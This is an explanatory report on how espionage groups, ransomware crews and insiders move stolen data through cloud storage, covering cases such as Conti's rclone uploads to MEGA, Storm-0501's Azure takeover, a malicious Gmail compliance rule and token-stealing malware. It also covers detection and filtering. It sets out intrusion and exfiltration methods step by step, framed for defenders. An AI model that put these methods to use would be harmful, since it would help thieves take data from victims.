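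If spies used cloud storage mainly to blend in, we would expect them to pick services their victims already use. OilRig fits this fairly well. Offices commonly use Microsoft 365, and ESET suggested that this was why OilRig saved these programs for the few victims it cared about most. Dropbox and OneDrive, both common in offices, also dominate the state-linked entries in MITRE's catalogue. But published reports rarely identify the services a victim used. ESET does not say whether the foreign ministry's staff used Dropbox, and if they didn't, Crutch's traffic could have stood out.

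Blending in does not explain other choices of service well. MEGA is probably an unusual destination for a defence ministry's computer, yet HAFNIUM used it and the attackers behind CamelClone planned to. Turla has also used 4shared, a consumer file-sharing site. OilRig was careless in other ways, with programs that ESET called unnecessarily noisy on the victim's machine. Blending in seems to be a real advantage that some groups value and others largely ignore.

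A related motive is to hide the group's other servers. An investigator who finds a server run by the group can look for other victims that contacted it and for other servers registered in the same way. OneDrive's address doesn't help them find either. ESET mentions this as a second reason for OilRig's switch to cloud services. Similarly, CyCraft reported that hosting most of its command servers on Google's cloud made Chimera harder to identify. This benefit doesn't depend on which services the victim normally uses, so it could also explain the choice of MEGA.

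Cost is a less convincing motive, because a state agency can afford to rent a server. ESET says Turla has considerable resources. SecuriTricks' *Cloud Cover* (2024), a summary of Symantec's report, mentions low-cost infrastructure as an attraction, but the saving is probably in the staff time needed to run a server.

The design of some groups' operations is better evidence that they treat accounts as disposable. CamelClone's operators used a separate MEGA account for each lure and registered one of them a week before the first known lure appeared. They also kept the files for each lure at a different address on the file-sharing site, which Seqrite believes reduced the risk of losing everything at once. OilBooster's backup way of getting a new token served a similar purpose.

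Some espionage groups may not need a cloud storage account to steal data. On 8 October 2026, ten agencies from seven countries published a joint advisory, the FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), about hackers helped by Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese company. According to its summary, the hackers guessed passwords for Exchange mail servers, used VPN software to keep their access, and took emails and login details with scripts. The summary doesn't mention cloud storage. Someone with a mailbox password can often read the mail directly from outside, and a VPN is another way to move files out. However, the advisory also lists an exfiltration program called Office-cli, whose name suggests a possible connection with Microsoft's online services, so the hackers may have used a cloud service too.

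### What the provider can do

Using cloud storage protects espionage groups from having a rented server seized by police or a domain name transferred by court order, since no government is going to seize Dropbox to stop one customer. The provider can still close that customer's account without a court order. Microsoft announced in *Exposing POLONIUM activity and infrastructure targeting Israeli organizations* (2022) that it had disabled a Lebanon-based group's OneDrive activity. Dropbox told Computer Weekly that it had "disabled user accounts immediately" after working with researchers on an APT29 campaign.

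The account can also provide clues to its owner's location. ESET collected the times of 506 uploads that Turla's operators had made to their Dropbox accounts. The uploads were the operators' own commands, so the times showed when the operators were working, not when their victims were active. The pattern suggested the UTC+3 time zone, which includes Moscow. The operators could have altered or deleted such records on a server of their own.

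A provider can close an account used for espionage only if it knows which account that is. Turla uploaded 506 files to Dropbox between October 2018 and July 2019, so it had working accounts there for at least nine months. Chimera had access to NXP's network for about two years. A group that collects the stolen files every few weeks loses little when an account is closed after that long.

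## Why do ransomware and extortion groups use the same services?

Ransomware is malware that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can charge for the key. A company with good backups can restore its files and refuse to pay, so many ransomware crews now copy the files first and threaten to publish them. Security companies call this double extortion. The crew has to get a lot of data out before the encryption starts and then store it while the victim decides whether to pay, and a cloud storage account lets them do both.

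### Double extortion

Backups have made encryption a weaker threat. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) cites Unit 42's finding that 11% of ransomware victims restored their files from backup in 2022, about 28% in 2023 and nearly half in 2024. But a backup doesn't stop a thief from publishing a copy. The crews in the study often took legal, personnel and accounting files. One crew searched for the words "passport" and "cyber insurance", perhaps to learn how much the victim's insurer would pay.

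CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2025), an advisory on the Medusa ransomware that American agencies updated in August 2026, describes how the threat works. Medusa's ransom note gives the victim 48 hours to make contact. The group names victims on a leak site, beside a countdown to the publication of their data. The site is on Tor, a network that hides where a site's server is. A victim can pay $10,000 to add a day to the countdown, and Medusa offers the data for sale before the countdown ends.

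Intruders have to steal the data before encrypting it, because encryption reveals the break-in and the victim may then disconnect everything. In every case Greetham had seen by May 2021, they copied the data long before they deployed the ransomware, often days before. A longer upload is more likely to be noticed, so a fast connection matters. Tor is slow, and sending the contents of a whole file server straight to a leak site would probably take too long. Greetham found that crews frequently stored the data on MEGA first.

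The cloud account may therefore hold the data only temporarily, and closing it later may achieve little. Paying for deletion is not reliable either. When police took down the LockBit ransomware group in February 2024, they found that it had kept victims' data despite promising to delete it, according to *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) by Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion. Coveware also describes a June 2026 theft of customer records from the software company Klue. Somebody reportedly paid for deletion, but a second criminal group had samples of the data and the names of the victims.

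### A five-day intrusion in August 2021

MITRE catalogues one Conti ransomware case as C0015. The DFIR Report's *CONTInuing the Bazar Ransomware Story* (2021) reconstructs it day by day without naming the victim. The intruders probably got in with a phishing email. Its Word attachment contained a macro, a small program that runs if the reader allows it, that installed malware called BazarLoader. Within two hours, the intruders were using Cobalt Strike to control machines in the network.

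MITRE ATT&CK's *C0015* (2022) says unidentified attackers probably followed a leaked, widely circulated Conti manual. They made copying mistakes, such as running a command without changing the victim-specific parts.

| Day | What the intruders did | What the victim could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 1, first two hours | Got in through the Word document and began exploring | A Word document starting other programs |
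| 1, later | Listed shared folders, reached a second server, uploaded files to MEGA | A saved list of shared folders, rclone running, traffic to MEGA |
| 2 | Opened the backup server and reviewed its settings | An unexpected remote session on the backup server |
| 4 | Uploaded more files to MEGA | Rclone running again, more traffic to MEGA |
| 5 | Installed a remote desktop program, then encrypted most of the network's computers | A remote desktop program in an odd folder, then ransom notes |

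The DFIR Report does not date the first upload, but describes it before the events of the second day. Each upload ran from about 19:00 to 22:00 UTC. If the first was on day one, about 69 hours passed before the second began on day four. Encryption came on day five, 2 to 26 hours after the second upload ended if the analysts counted days in UTC. We can't tell whether the intruders waited for employees to go home, because we don't know where the victim was.

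The intruders used rclone to copy files from shared folders, limiting it to files changed in the past two years and skipping any already in the account. If they chose the same folders on day four, the second upload would have added only new files and any the first had missed.

They also capped the upload speed at about 10 megabytes per second. The DFIR Report gives no total for the stolen data, but three hours of uploading at that speed comes to about 110 GB. If both uploads used the cap, they could have moved at most about 220 GB together, and the real figure may be much lower.

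The uploads were not well hidden. Rclone ran under its own name on the server, and The DFIR Report lists a ready-made network rule that detects uploads to MEGA's file storage. The rule checks only the destination, so it also works on encrypted traffic. A company that used the rule and had somebody watching the alerts could have interrupted the first upload. If it had found the alert the next morning, it would have lost those files but still had about three days to prevent the ransomware encryption.

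### Akira, Medusa and Scattered Spider

Some later victims had much less time. CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2024), an advisory on the Akira ransomware that American and European agencies updated in November 2025, reports that in some incidents Akira's operators took data just over two hours after first getting in. At that point in C0015, the intruders had only started exploring. Akira may have links to the defunct Conti group. By late September 2025, it had claimed about $244 million in proceeds.

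Cloud storage is only one of the ways Akira exfiltrates data. CISA lists MEGA as a destination and rclone as one of the tools, but also describes transfers to servers with WinSCP and FileZilla, two ordinary file transfer programs. In some cases, Akira's operators sent the data through an encrypted tunnel they set up with another legitimate service.

Medusa had more than 500 victims by April 2026. Its developers supply the ransomware to affiliates, who carry out the break-ins. According to a CISA advisory, Medusa's operators use rclone to send files to Medusa's own command servers, but CISA labels this as exfiltration to cloud storage. MITRE cites an earlier version of the advisory in its entry on Medusa. It also cites a Symantec article, which may contain better evidence of exfiltration to cloud storage. If it doesn't, Medusa doesn't belong among the eight criminal entries in MITRE's cloud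 storage list.

An organisation can block Medusa's servers once it knows their addresses, and CISA has published the address of one that received stolen data.

Scattered Spider gets into large companies by persuading their help desks to give it access. In July 2025 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and its American, British and Canadian counterparts reported that the group had recently sent stolen data to several places, including MEGA and Amazon S3, an object storage service that customers pay for by the amount used and fill through an API. Sometimes the group encrypts nothing and only threatens to release the data. The Record adds that in many incidents the group looked for the victim's access to Snowflake, a company that stores large amounts of business data, to steal in bulk.

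This is weak evidence of a general move from MEGA to rented object storage, because Scattered Spider used both and the Akira advisory still listed MEGA four months later. Storm-0501 is a clearer example of a single group switching, from MEGA to copying data with Microsoft's AzCopy. Sadayappan and colleagues list Azure, Amazon's cloud, Backblaze, Google Drive, OneDrive and MEGA among the destinations for data stolen in the ransomware cases that Mandiant handled in 2025. In several incidents, the thieves used AzCopy to send data to Azure storage they controlled. Criminals therefore seem to have added object storage to the services they already used.

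The reasons are mostly guesswork. Object storage can be faster for one very large archive and harder to single out. Schoenfeld and Didier noted that thefts are difficult to detect when the data goes to a service companies commonly use, such as Google Drive or Amazon S3. They found that ransomware crews very often chose services that companies don't normally use, and gave MEGA as their main example. Convenience therefore explains why criminals first went to MEGA better than a wish to blend in does, since a crew with a MEGA account doesn't have to run a file server. If more companies now block or watch MEGA, S3 becomes more attractive, but none of these sources quotes a criminal saying so.

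### Theft without encryption

Some groups have stopped using encryption altogether. Bavi Sadayappan told CyberScoop that theft-only extortion grew from about 2% of incidents in 2020 to more than 15% in 2025, while incidents involving ransomware fell from 39% in 2024 to 31% in 2025. The security company Arctic Wolf saw a sharper change, with "data incidents" rising from 2% to 22% of its cases in a single year, according to SecurityBrief UK. Sadayappan and Arctic Wolf may define the category differently, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

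Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* describes how CL0P, a ransomware group that now mostly steals data without encrypting it, attacks many organisations in one campaign. The group buys an unknown flaw in a widely used file transfer or storage product, breaks into as many copies as it can before anybody notices, and takes as much data as possible from each victim. It then extorts the victims one by one.

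Silent Ransom picks its victims more carefully. It targets law firms, usually by phoning employees and posing as IT support. In some recent cases its people walked into the office and stole files from the firm's computers. Coveware says these thefts helped push the average ransom in the second quarter of 2026 up to about $1.9 million, although the median fell to $150,000. Only 15% of its clients who faced theft alone paid, a record low. Theft alone therefore seems to bring in few payments but occasionally a very large one, which gives a group reason either to attack many victims or to look for unusually sensitive files.

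The upload is then the victim's last chance to stop the crime. A company that misses it may not learn of the theft until the ransom demand arrives.

### How often do rclone and MEGA appear?

Sadayappan and colleagues found confirmed or suspected data theft in about 77% of the ransomware intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 57% in 2024. Rclone appeared in about 28% of the intrusions with data theft, and ordinary file transfer programs such as FileZilla and WinSCP appeared in 26%. The study gives no percentage for MEGA or any other destination, and it excludes extortion that involved only data theft.

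Mandiant would not tell CyberScoop how many ransomware cases it handled. One of its managers explained that people disagree about what counts as one incident or two. Without the number of cases, we can't tell how much of the rise from 57% to 77% might be chance.

ReliaQuest found rclone in 57% of the incidents it studied, about double Mandiant's figure. The difference could come from the clients, the period or the way each company chose its cases. Both figures suggest that rclone is common, but watching for it may not catch most thefts.

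Mandiant's figures also imply that about 7% of its 2025 incidents were ransomware cases with both data theft and rclone (28% of 77% of 31%). But Mandiant recorded exfiltration to cloud storage in 2.9% of its 2025 investigations. The percentages may not have exactly the same base, but the gap is large. Some of the thieves probably used rclone to send data to rented servers, and in other cases investigators may have found the program without learning where the data went.

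Coveware found exfiltration in 76% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026. It says attackers favoured legitimate web services, cloud storage and file transfer tools, but doesn't give a figure for each. It doesn't state the number of cases either, but its percentages by industry (17.2% software, 14.1% healthcare and 13.1% professional services) and by company size all fit a total of 99 or a multiple of 99. If there were 99 cases, a change of a few percentage points between quarters would mean very little.

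Each company sees only its own clients. Coveware negotiates with extortionists, so its cases may include more victims who are at least considering payment. Three-quarters of its clients that quarter had between 11 and 10,000 employees. Victims who restore from backup without outside help, or who never discover the theft, don't appear in anyone's figures.

### How do criminals differ from spies?

Speed is the best-documented difference between spies and extortionists. Chimera stayed in one network for up to three years, while the C0015 intruders finished in five days and Akira has taken data in about two hours. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because extortionists, unlike spies, announce themselves when they finish. A quick theft by spies might never appear in a public report.

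Extortionists also tolerate discovery, but only after the upload. Akira's operators have phoned victims to pressure them, and Medusa advertises its thefts. Until the upload is finished they have good reason to hide, and Medusa's operators rename rclone to avoid notice. Spies have reason to stay hidden afterwards too, since the intruders at NXP could not have kept returning for more than two years if the company had known about them.

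Too few totals have been published to test the common assumption that criminals take more data than spies, and the 220 GB figure for C0015 is only a maximum. The assumption is plausible, and CL0P's method fits it. A threat to publish everything is frightening even if the thief has read none of it, while a spy may want only certain designs or messages.

Criminal and state-linked groups overlap more in their choice of provider than MITRE's catalogue suggests. The catalogue lists criminals as users of MEGA but not of OneDrive or Dropbox. However, Sadayappan and colleagues saw several ransomware crews send data to OneDrive accounts that the crews controlled, and MITRE also lists three state-linked groups as users of MEGA. Dropbox may still be used mainly by state-linked groups, since Sadayappan and colleagues don't name it as a ransomware destination, though they don't present their list as complete.

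Spies and extortionists also both use rclone. A defender who finds it sending files to MEGA or OneDrive can't tell from that alone which kind of thief is responsible, and should prepare for encryption within hours.

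## What happens when the thief uses the victim's own cloud or a personal account?

In most of the thefts described so far, the files crossed the victim's network, so a firewall or proxy could at least log a large upload. But many companies now keep much of their data in the cloud, and a thief who signs in there can often take it without sending anything through the company's network. An employee who uploads files to a personal account may well use that network, but the upload can go to a service that the employer has to permit.

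### Data that is already in the cloud

Suppose the engineering firm keeps its drawings in its own Dropbox tenant and an intruder steals an employee's password. The intruder can sign in from another country and download the drawings. They travel from Dropbox's servers to the intruder's computer without passing through the firm's network, so the firm's firewall doesn't log the download and default-deny egress can't stop it.

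The intruder could also share the drawings with another Dropbox account. MITRE lists this kind of transfer, within one provider, as T1537. An administrator's account gives the intruder more options. In Google Drive, for example, an administrator can transfer a departing employee's files to someone else. CraftedSignal (2024) published a detection rule for this feature because an intruder could use it to transfer files to an account they control.

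The provider's audit log then becomes the victim's main evidence. It can record sign-ins, changes to settings and sometimes each file an account opens, but the more detailed records may exist only if the victim turned them on before the theft.

### Storm-0501

Storm-0501 is a criminal group that attacked American school districts with ransomware in 2021 and has since moved much of its work into the cloud. Microsoft (2025) describes the group's attack on a large company whose subsidiaries had separate user directories and separate tenants in Azure, Microsoft's rented computing and storage service. Only one tenant had Microsoft's security software for laptops and servers, and the attackers checked for it on the machines they reached.

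The group already had administrator rights in one of the company's internal directories. It got from there to the cloud data in five steps:

1. It took over a server that copies user accounts from the internal directory to Microsoft's cloud. It then tried to sign in to the cloud as several privileged users, but failed because the company required a second factor, such as a code from a phone, and set other sign-in conditions.
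2. It moved to a similar server that served another tenant. There it found an account with full administrator rights and no second factor registered. The account didn't belong to a person.
3. It reset this account's password in the internal directory, and the server copied the new password to the cloud. The group signed in and registered a second factor of its own.
4. It made itself owner of all the Azure subscriptions it could reach, opened storage accounts to the internet and took their access keys.
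5. It copied the data to its own infrastructure with AzCopy, then deleted as many of the originals and backups as it could.

Microsoft doesn't say whether the group's infrastructure was also in Azure. If it was, the theft fits T1537. Either way, the group probably opened the storage to the internet to copy the data from outside, so the office network probably carried only sign-ins and administrative commands, which went to Microsoft addresses that the company used every day.

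Azure's activity log records changes to settings, and Microsoft's advice on hunting for the group includes searches for each change in the fourth step. These changes are better warnings than a large transfer because they happen before the copying starts. A company may also have few innocent reasons to open a private storage account to the internet. Microsoft's security product for storage can raise an alert when an unusual amount of data leaves an account, but the customer has to enable it.

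Microsoft also recommends private endpoints, which let a company keep its storage off the public internet. This would stop an intruder who had only an access key, but it might not have stopped Storm-0501, which owned the subscriptions and could change their settings. The group removed several other protections, including locks against deletion. Requiring a second factor on the administrator account would probably have helped more, since that requirement had already helped keep the group out of the first tenant.

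Storm-0501 could not delete some of the storage. The group tried to encrypt it with a new key and then deleted the key, but Azure keeps deleted keys for 90 days by default, so the company could recover the key. The group sent its ransom demand through Microsoft Teams, using an employee's account.

### UNC6508's mail rule

UNC6508, an espionage group that Google links to China, took email from a North American medical research institution without downloading a mailbox. *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, 2026) traces the intrusion to September 2023, when the group broke into a server running REDCap, a program that medical researchers use for surveys and databases. Three months later, the group installed malware that recorded the passwords of people who signed in. The malware stayed for more than a year, reinstalling itself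 whenever the institution updated REDCap.

The group eventually used the stolen passwords to get into an administrator account for the institution's Google Workspace email, where it created a content compliance rule. Organisations use such rules to manage messages that contain certain words or patterns, for example to stop staff from emailing patient records. By default, a rule covers everybody in a unit of the organisation.

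The intruders named their rule "Patroit", apparently a misspelling of "Patriot". It checked messages that staff sent or received and blind-copied each match to a Gmail account the group controlled. According to The Hacker News (2026), the rule looked for nearly 150 keywords, search terms and email addresses, on subjects including military strategy, AI, uncrewed vehicles and medical research. One term was chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that broke out in China's Guangdong province in July 2025. If the group added the term because of the outbreak, it was still revising the list about two years after the break-in.

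Google's servers made the copies, so the institution's network carried no extra traffic. *Gmail Content Compliance* (2026), a post on the independent blog trackr.live, points out that checks on individual mailboxes would also have missed the rule. Those checks look for forwarding set up by individual users, but this rule was set at the organisation level.

Google doesn't report how many messages the group received. The group got into the administrator account more than a year after September 2023, and Google saw the group's activity continue until November 2025, so the rule can't have run for much more than 14 months. Google closed the Gmail account after finding it. The group had obtained that account from a mass creation service and signed in only through American IP addresses, so the sign-in records alone would not have looked foreign.

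The best record of this theft is the Workspace admin audit log, which shows when a compliance rule is created. An alert on that event could have notified the institution the same day. However, according to trackr.live, Google is renaming these events and retiring the old names after August 2026, so an alert that searches for an old name could stop working unnoticed. Whitsell and colleagues recommend reviewing the compliance rules themselves as well as the log. Because there are only a few rules to read, an administrator might well have questioned one called "Patroit".

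They also recommend DLP rules that block or report the sharing of sensitive data with outsiders. It is unclear whether these rules would have caught a copy made by another mail rule, and an intruder with administrator rights might have been able to switch them off.

CyberScoop reports that Google believes it has found only a fraction of the group's victims. Google found the malware at several organisations in the United States and Canada, but describes the mail rule in detail for only one of them, so the other victims may have lost data in other ways.

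### COLD RELIC's download of a whole drive

In late 2025, COLD RELIC, a Russian espionage group that researchers also call COLDRIVER or Star Blizzard, took over an administrator account at an American organisation and used it to download the entire cloud drive and the employee directories. The group also searched for passwords and personnel records. Antoniuk (2026) summarises Mandiant's investigation in *Russian cyber-espionage group used stolen cloud data to hack into organizations*.

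The group stayed for several months, reading email through third-party applications and regaining access after the organisation changed passwords and ended users' sessions. Connected applications are useful to an intruder because each may hold its own access token, which can remain valid after a password change. To remove the intruder, an organisation therefore has to review connected applications too.

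Google Threat Intelligence Group's *COLD RELIC* (2026) describes how the attackers used the first break-in to carry out others. In 2026 they used the stolen information to pose as an employee and contacted someone at a second American organisation through an encrypted messaging app. After some conversation, they sent links that captured Microsoft login details and access tokens, then downloaded large amounts of data from that person's cloud storage.

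Antoniuk doesn't name the victims or say how much data was taken or which records Mandiant used. A log of file access should show one account downloading a whole drive. If the administrator account used a bulk export instead, the log might contain only one export event, so an alert that counts downloads could miss it. At the second organisation, the clearest sign would probably have been a sign-in from an unfamiliar device or address followed by many downloads.

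In both cases the files could have gone straight from the provider to COLD RELIC's computers. The group may not have needed its own storage account, so there may have been no account for a provider to close.

### BrokerSiphon

BrokerSiphon is a program that copies files from one Microsoft 365 tenant to another. *Grand Theft Token* (Pham, 2026) describes an intrusion that the security company TENEX.AI analysed, in which criminals used the program. The attackers flooded an employee's inbox with junk mail, then called the employee on Microsoft Teams, posing as IT support. They persuaded the employee to open Quick Assist, a Windows feature for remote help, and used it to install malware.

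Windows stores access tokens so that employees don't have to sign in again for every Microsoft program. BrokerSiphon takes these tokens and uses them to download the employee's files from OneDrive, SharePoint and Teams. BrokerSiphon doesn't need a password or a second factor, because the employee has already supplied them. It then uploads the files to a tenant that the attackers control.

Unlike the mail rule, this theft may have sent data through the office network. The tokens were on the employee's computer, so BrokerSiphon probably ran there, downloading each file and uploading it again. A proxy could then have logged the volume in both directions, but both the source and the destination would have been Microsoft services. The attackers' other traffic also looked ordinary. Their malware took its commands from Google Drive and Google Sheets, and they reached the internal network through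 Microsoft's relay servers for Teams calls.

The company's Microsoft 365 audit log could show one user downloading an unusual number of files. It would not show the upload, because that happened in the attackers' tenant. A tenant restriction is meant to block this kind of upload. The company could also have acted earlier by blocking Teams calls from unknown outside accounts, or by removing Quick Assist if its real IT staff didn't use it.

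Pham concluded with moderate confidence that the attackers were affiliated with the ransomware group The Gentlemen. The oldest version of BrokerSiphon could also encrypt files. The attackers had placed it on the machine with a ransom note, but with encryption switched off. They may have planned to encrypt later, or to rely on the stolen files alone.

### Linwei Ding and Google's AI secrets

An insider already has permission to read the files and doesn't need to steal a password. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's network and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account, according to trial evidence described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*.

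The documents described the data centres where Google trains and runs large AI models. Some covered its Tensor Processing Units, chips that Google designs for AI, and its systems built on graphics processors. Others explained the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer, and a custom network card called SmartNIC. Model weights are not on the Justice Department's list. The documents might have helped a rival build a similar supercomputer, but would not have let it run a copy of Google's models.

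Around June 2022, soon after the uploads began, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) identifies the company as Rongshu. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company, Zhisuan, and acting as its chief executive while still working for Google. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied for a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai.

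In December 2023, at least seven months after the last upload, Ding downloaded the documents from the cloud account to his own computer. He resigned from Google less than two weeks later.

The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says that Google detected the theft, reported it and testified, but doesn't explain how or when Google detected it. The dates suggest that the detection came late. If Google had known about the uploads in April 2023, it would presumably have secured the account before Ding could download the documents in December. Prosecutors first charged him in March 2024.

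The size of the uploads would not have exposed him. Business Today reports that prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. Even the higher figure is only about 20 files a week over a year. Text documents are small, and a software engineer may upload far more than that on an ordinary workday.

The destination wouldn't have looked suspicious either, because Google could hardly forbid its engineers to connect to Google Cloud. Google might have found the uploads by checking whether each employee's computer was sending files to an approved account. DLP software on Ding's work computer might also have recognised confidential documents, unless he had changed them too much. As the provider, Google presumably also had records of the account, but its security staff would have needed a reason, and perhaps legal permission, to look at one customer among millions.

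Google had another chance to catch Ding when he resigned, because a review of all his uploads from the previous two years might have revealed the theft. By then, though, the files were on his own computer. A record of outside jobs would have given Google a reason to review his uploads sooner, but Ding kept his work for the Chinese companies secret.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out part of the verdict (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The espionage charges required proof that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, and Chhabria found too little evidence of this. The seven theft convictions stand. In his ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble"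 (quoted in Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). This makes the case more worrying for employers, because even a disorganised thief could upload secrets for about a year.

Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one year minus a day in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay Google more than $189,000 for some or all of its losses. His fine was $25,000 according to Business Today, but $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. In October the US State Department sanctioned his business network, which consists of five Chinese entities according to Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

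### OpenAI's allegation about personal accounts

OpenAI has made a similar allegation against a former employee, but no court has ruled on it and Apple, the employee's next employer, denies it. *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes OpenAI's court filing in San Jose, California, on 14 October 2026. According to OpenAI, the unnamed employee came from Apple, stayed for six months and sent more than 100 secret files about an unreleased device, including images and manufacturing data, to personal accounts. OpenAI says that he sent some of them just after midnight in Singapore on 2 June, his last day, and that he presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple managers.

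Apple told Reuters that its rules prevent new staff from using confidential data from earlier jobs, and that it had found no evidence for OpenAI's claims. Its lawyers wrote in a letter to OpenAI that there were no OpenAI files on Apple's servers and that the phone numbers OpenAI had named did not match the employee's work number. Apple also complained that OpenAI went to court instead of answering the letter.

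Both companies have an interest in how the court sees the dispute. Apple sued OpenAI in July, alleging that former Apple employees had taken hardware secrets to OpenAI. In an October filing, OpenAI asked for time to investigate and perhaps bring counterclaims later.

Apple's denial mainly concerns what reached Apple. The employee could have sent files to himself without Apple receiving them, so both companies' statements about the files could be true. Cloud storage also may not have been involved, because "personal accounts" could mean email or a messaging service.

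If the allegation is accurate, the exact time suggests OpenAI had a log of the transfer, perhaps from the employee's computer or from its own file-sharing service. A log can support a lawsuit, but it protects the files only if somebody acts on it quickly. OpenAI could have reduced the risk by limiting the employee's access to the device files once it knew he was leaving, or by reviewing large transfers during his last days.

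## Why do domain blocklists fail against this traffic?

A company can block a storage provider only if its own staff can work without it. Google's engineers needed Google Cloud, and BrokerSiphon's victim needed Microsoft 365. To stop such a theft without disrupting ordinary work, a filter has to distinguish the thief's upload from an employee's. Whether it can depends on how much of each connection it can inspect.

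### What a filter can read

Suppose the engineering firm also uses Microsoft 365, and a program on an employee's laptop uploads a drawing to OneDrive. The upload takes four steps:

1. The laptop looks up the server's name in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numerical IP addresses.
2. It connects to the IP address it received.
3. It sends an opening message, the ClientHello, to set up TLS encryption. This message normally contains the server's name in readable form, because one machine may host many sites and has to know which one the laptop wants.
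4. It sends the upload request. TLS encrypts all of this, including the folder and file name, the access token and the drawing itself.

Blocking a domain at the DNS lookup is easy, since the firm's DNS server only has to refuse to return an address. But the block covers the whole domain, so it can't stop traffic to one OneDrive account while allowing another. It also fails if a program encrypts its lookups and sends them to a DNS server outside the firm. *Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* (Campling, Vixie and colleagues, 2026) suggests forcing every managed device to use a DNS server the firm has chosen.

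Blocking an IP address works no matter how the laptop found it, but many services can share one address. If the firm blocked an address that a thief had used to reach OneDrive, it might also cut off other Microsoft services that its staff need.

Filters now use the server name in the ClientHello more than any other clue. They also used the server's certificate, which was readable until TLS 1.3 encrypted it. The name is less trustworthy than a certificate because the connecting program supplies it, and it can differ from the service that the program reaches. According to Campling and colleagues, proxies therefore tend to treat the name as provisional. A proxy can open its own connection to the server, fetch the certificate, check the site's category or reputation, and then decide whether to allow the laptop's connection.

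In the OneDrive example, these checks would confirm that the server belongs to Microsoft, but they would not show whose account was receiving the drawing.

### Two uploads that look the same

CreepyDrive, malware that Microsoft analysed in June 2022, worked this way. It belonged to POLONIUM, the Lebanon-based espionage group whose OneDrive activity Microsoft disabled. The group put a refresh token for its own OneDrive account into the malware. CreepyDrive sent this token to Microsoft's normal sign-in service, received an access token, and used Microsoft's ordinary API to read a file called data.txt in the group's account. If that file contained the word "upload" and the location of a document, CreepyDrive copied the document from the victim's machine to the account.

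All of these requests went to Microsoft, which said the malware used OneDrive "in the same way that a legitimate customer would".

Suppose a thief runs similar malware on the engineering firm's laptop while an approved backup program uploads drawings to the firm's tenant through the same API. The table compares the two uploads.

| What the filter examines | Approved upload | Thief's upload |
|---|---|---|
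| DNS lookup | Microsoft's API server | Microsoft's API server |
| IP address | Microsoft's | Microsoft's |
| Server name in the ClientHello | Microsoft's API server | Microsoft's API server |
| Time and volume | Depends on the files | Much the same for the same files |
| Folder and file name, after decryption | Chosen by the firm | Chosen by the thief |
| Account, after decryption | Token for the firm's tenant | Token for the thief's account |
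| Content, after decryption | A drawing | The same drawing, unless the thief encrypted it |

A rule based on the DNS lookup, IP address or server name would have to block both the thief's upload and the firm's backups, or neither. An alarm on upload volume might catch the theft, but only if it was larger than the firm's normal backups. The clearest difference is the account used, which the filter can identify only through TLS inspection, in which a company gateway decrypts outbound traffic, examines it and re-encrypts it.

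Some services do reveal the customer earlier. The server name of a company's SharePoint site, for example, normally begins with the company's tenant name, so a filter could allow that site and block others. This doesn't help when customers share one server name, as they do on the API that CreepyDrive used.

Some of POLONIUM's malware and its backup tunnel connected to servers that the group controlled. Microsoft published nine IP addresses for these, which a company could add to its blocklist that day. CreepyDrive used OneDrive, so it had no such address to block. Microsoft instead offered antivirus signatures and log searches, such as one for requests to the OneDrive file paths that the malware habitually used. A company whose logs contained only server names could not have run that search.

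### Shared servers and Encrypted Client Hello

For smaller services, even the server name may be hidden. Many websites use a content delivery network (CDN), a company that answers visitors from its own servers on a site's behalf, usually to make the site faster or protect it from attack. Cloudflare does this for millions of sites. Visitors to unrelated sites may connect to the same Cloudflare address, so blocking that address can cut off many sites besides the intended one. Ristić (2026), in *ECH Is Done, But Can We Make It Work?*, reports that major parts of Cloudflare's network stop working in Spain during football matches.

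The readable server name is often the only good way to tell such sites apart. Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), which became an internet standard in March 2026, hides it. Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, in *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, describe the process:

1. The site's operator or CDN publishes an encryption key, usually in the site's DNS records.
2. The browser writes a ClientHello containing the real server name and encrypts it with that key.
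3. It places the encrypted message inside a second, readable ClientHello, which names only the CDN or another shared front for many sites.
4. The CDN decrypts the inner message and connects the browser to the right site.

A filter can then see that the laptop is connecting to Cloudflare, but not which Cloudflare customer's site it is visiting. The protection also depends on encrypted DNS, because an ordinary lookup would reveal the site's name first. If the CDN can't decrypt the message because the browser has an old key, the CDN sends a new one and the browser tries again. The standard doesn't let the browser send the real name unencrypted after such a failure, because a filter could then cause failures deliberately to expose it.

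In *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues looked up 13.4 million domains and found in February 2025 that 1.1 million of them, or 8.2%, offered ECH. Cloudflare ran 99.99% of those. In July 2025 the researchers checked a list of the million most popular domains, and 15.6% of the ones that responded offered ECH. The two samples are different, so comparing these figures doesn't show how much ECH use grew.

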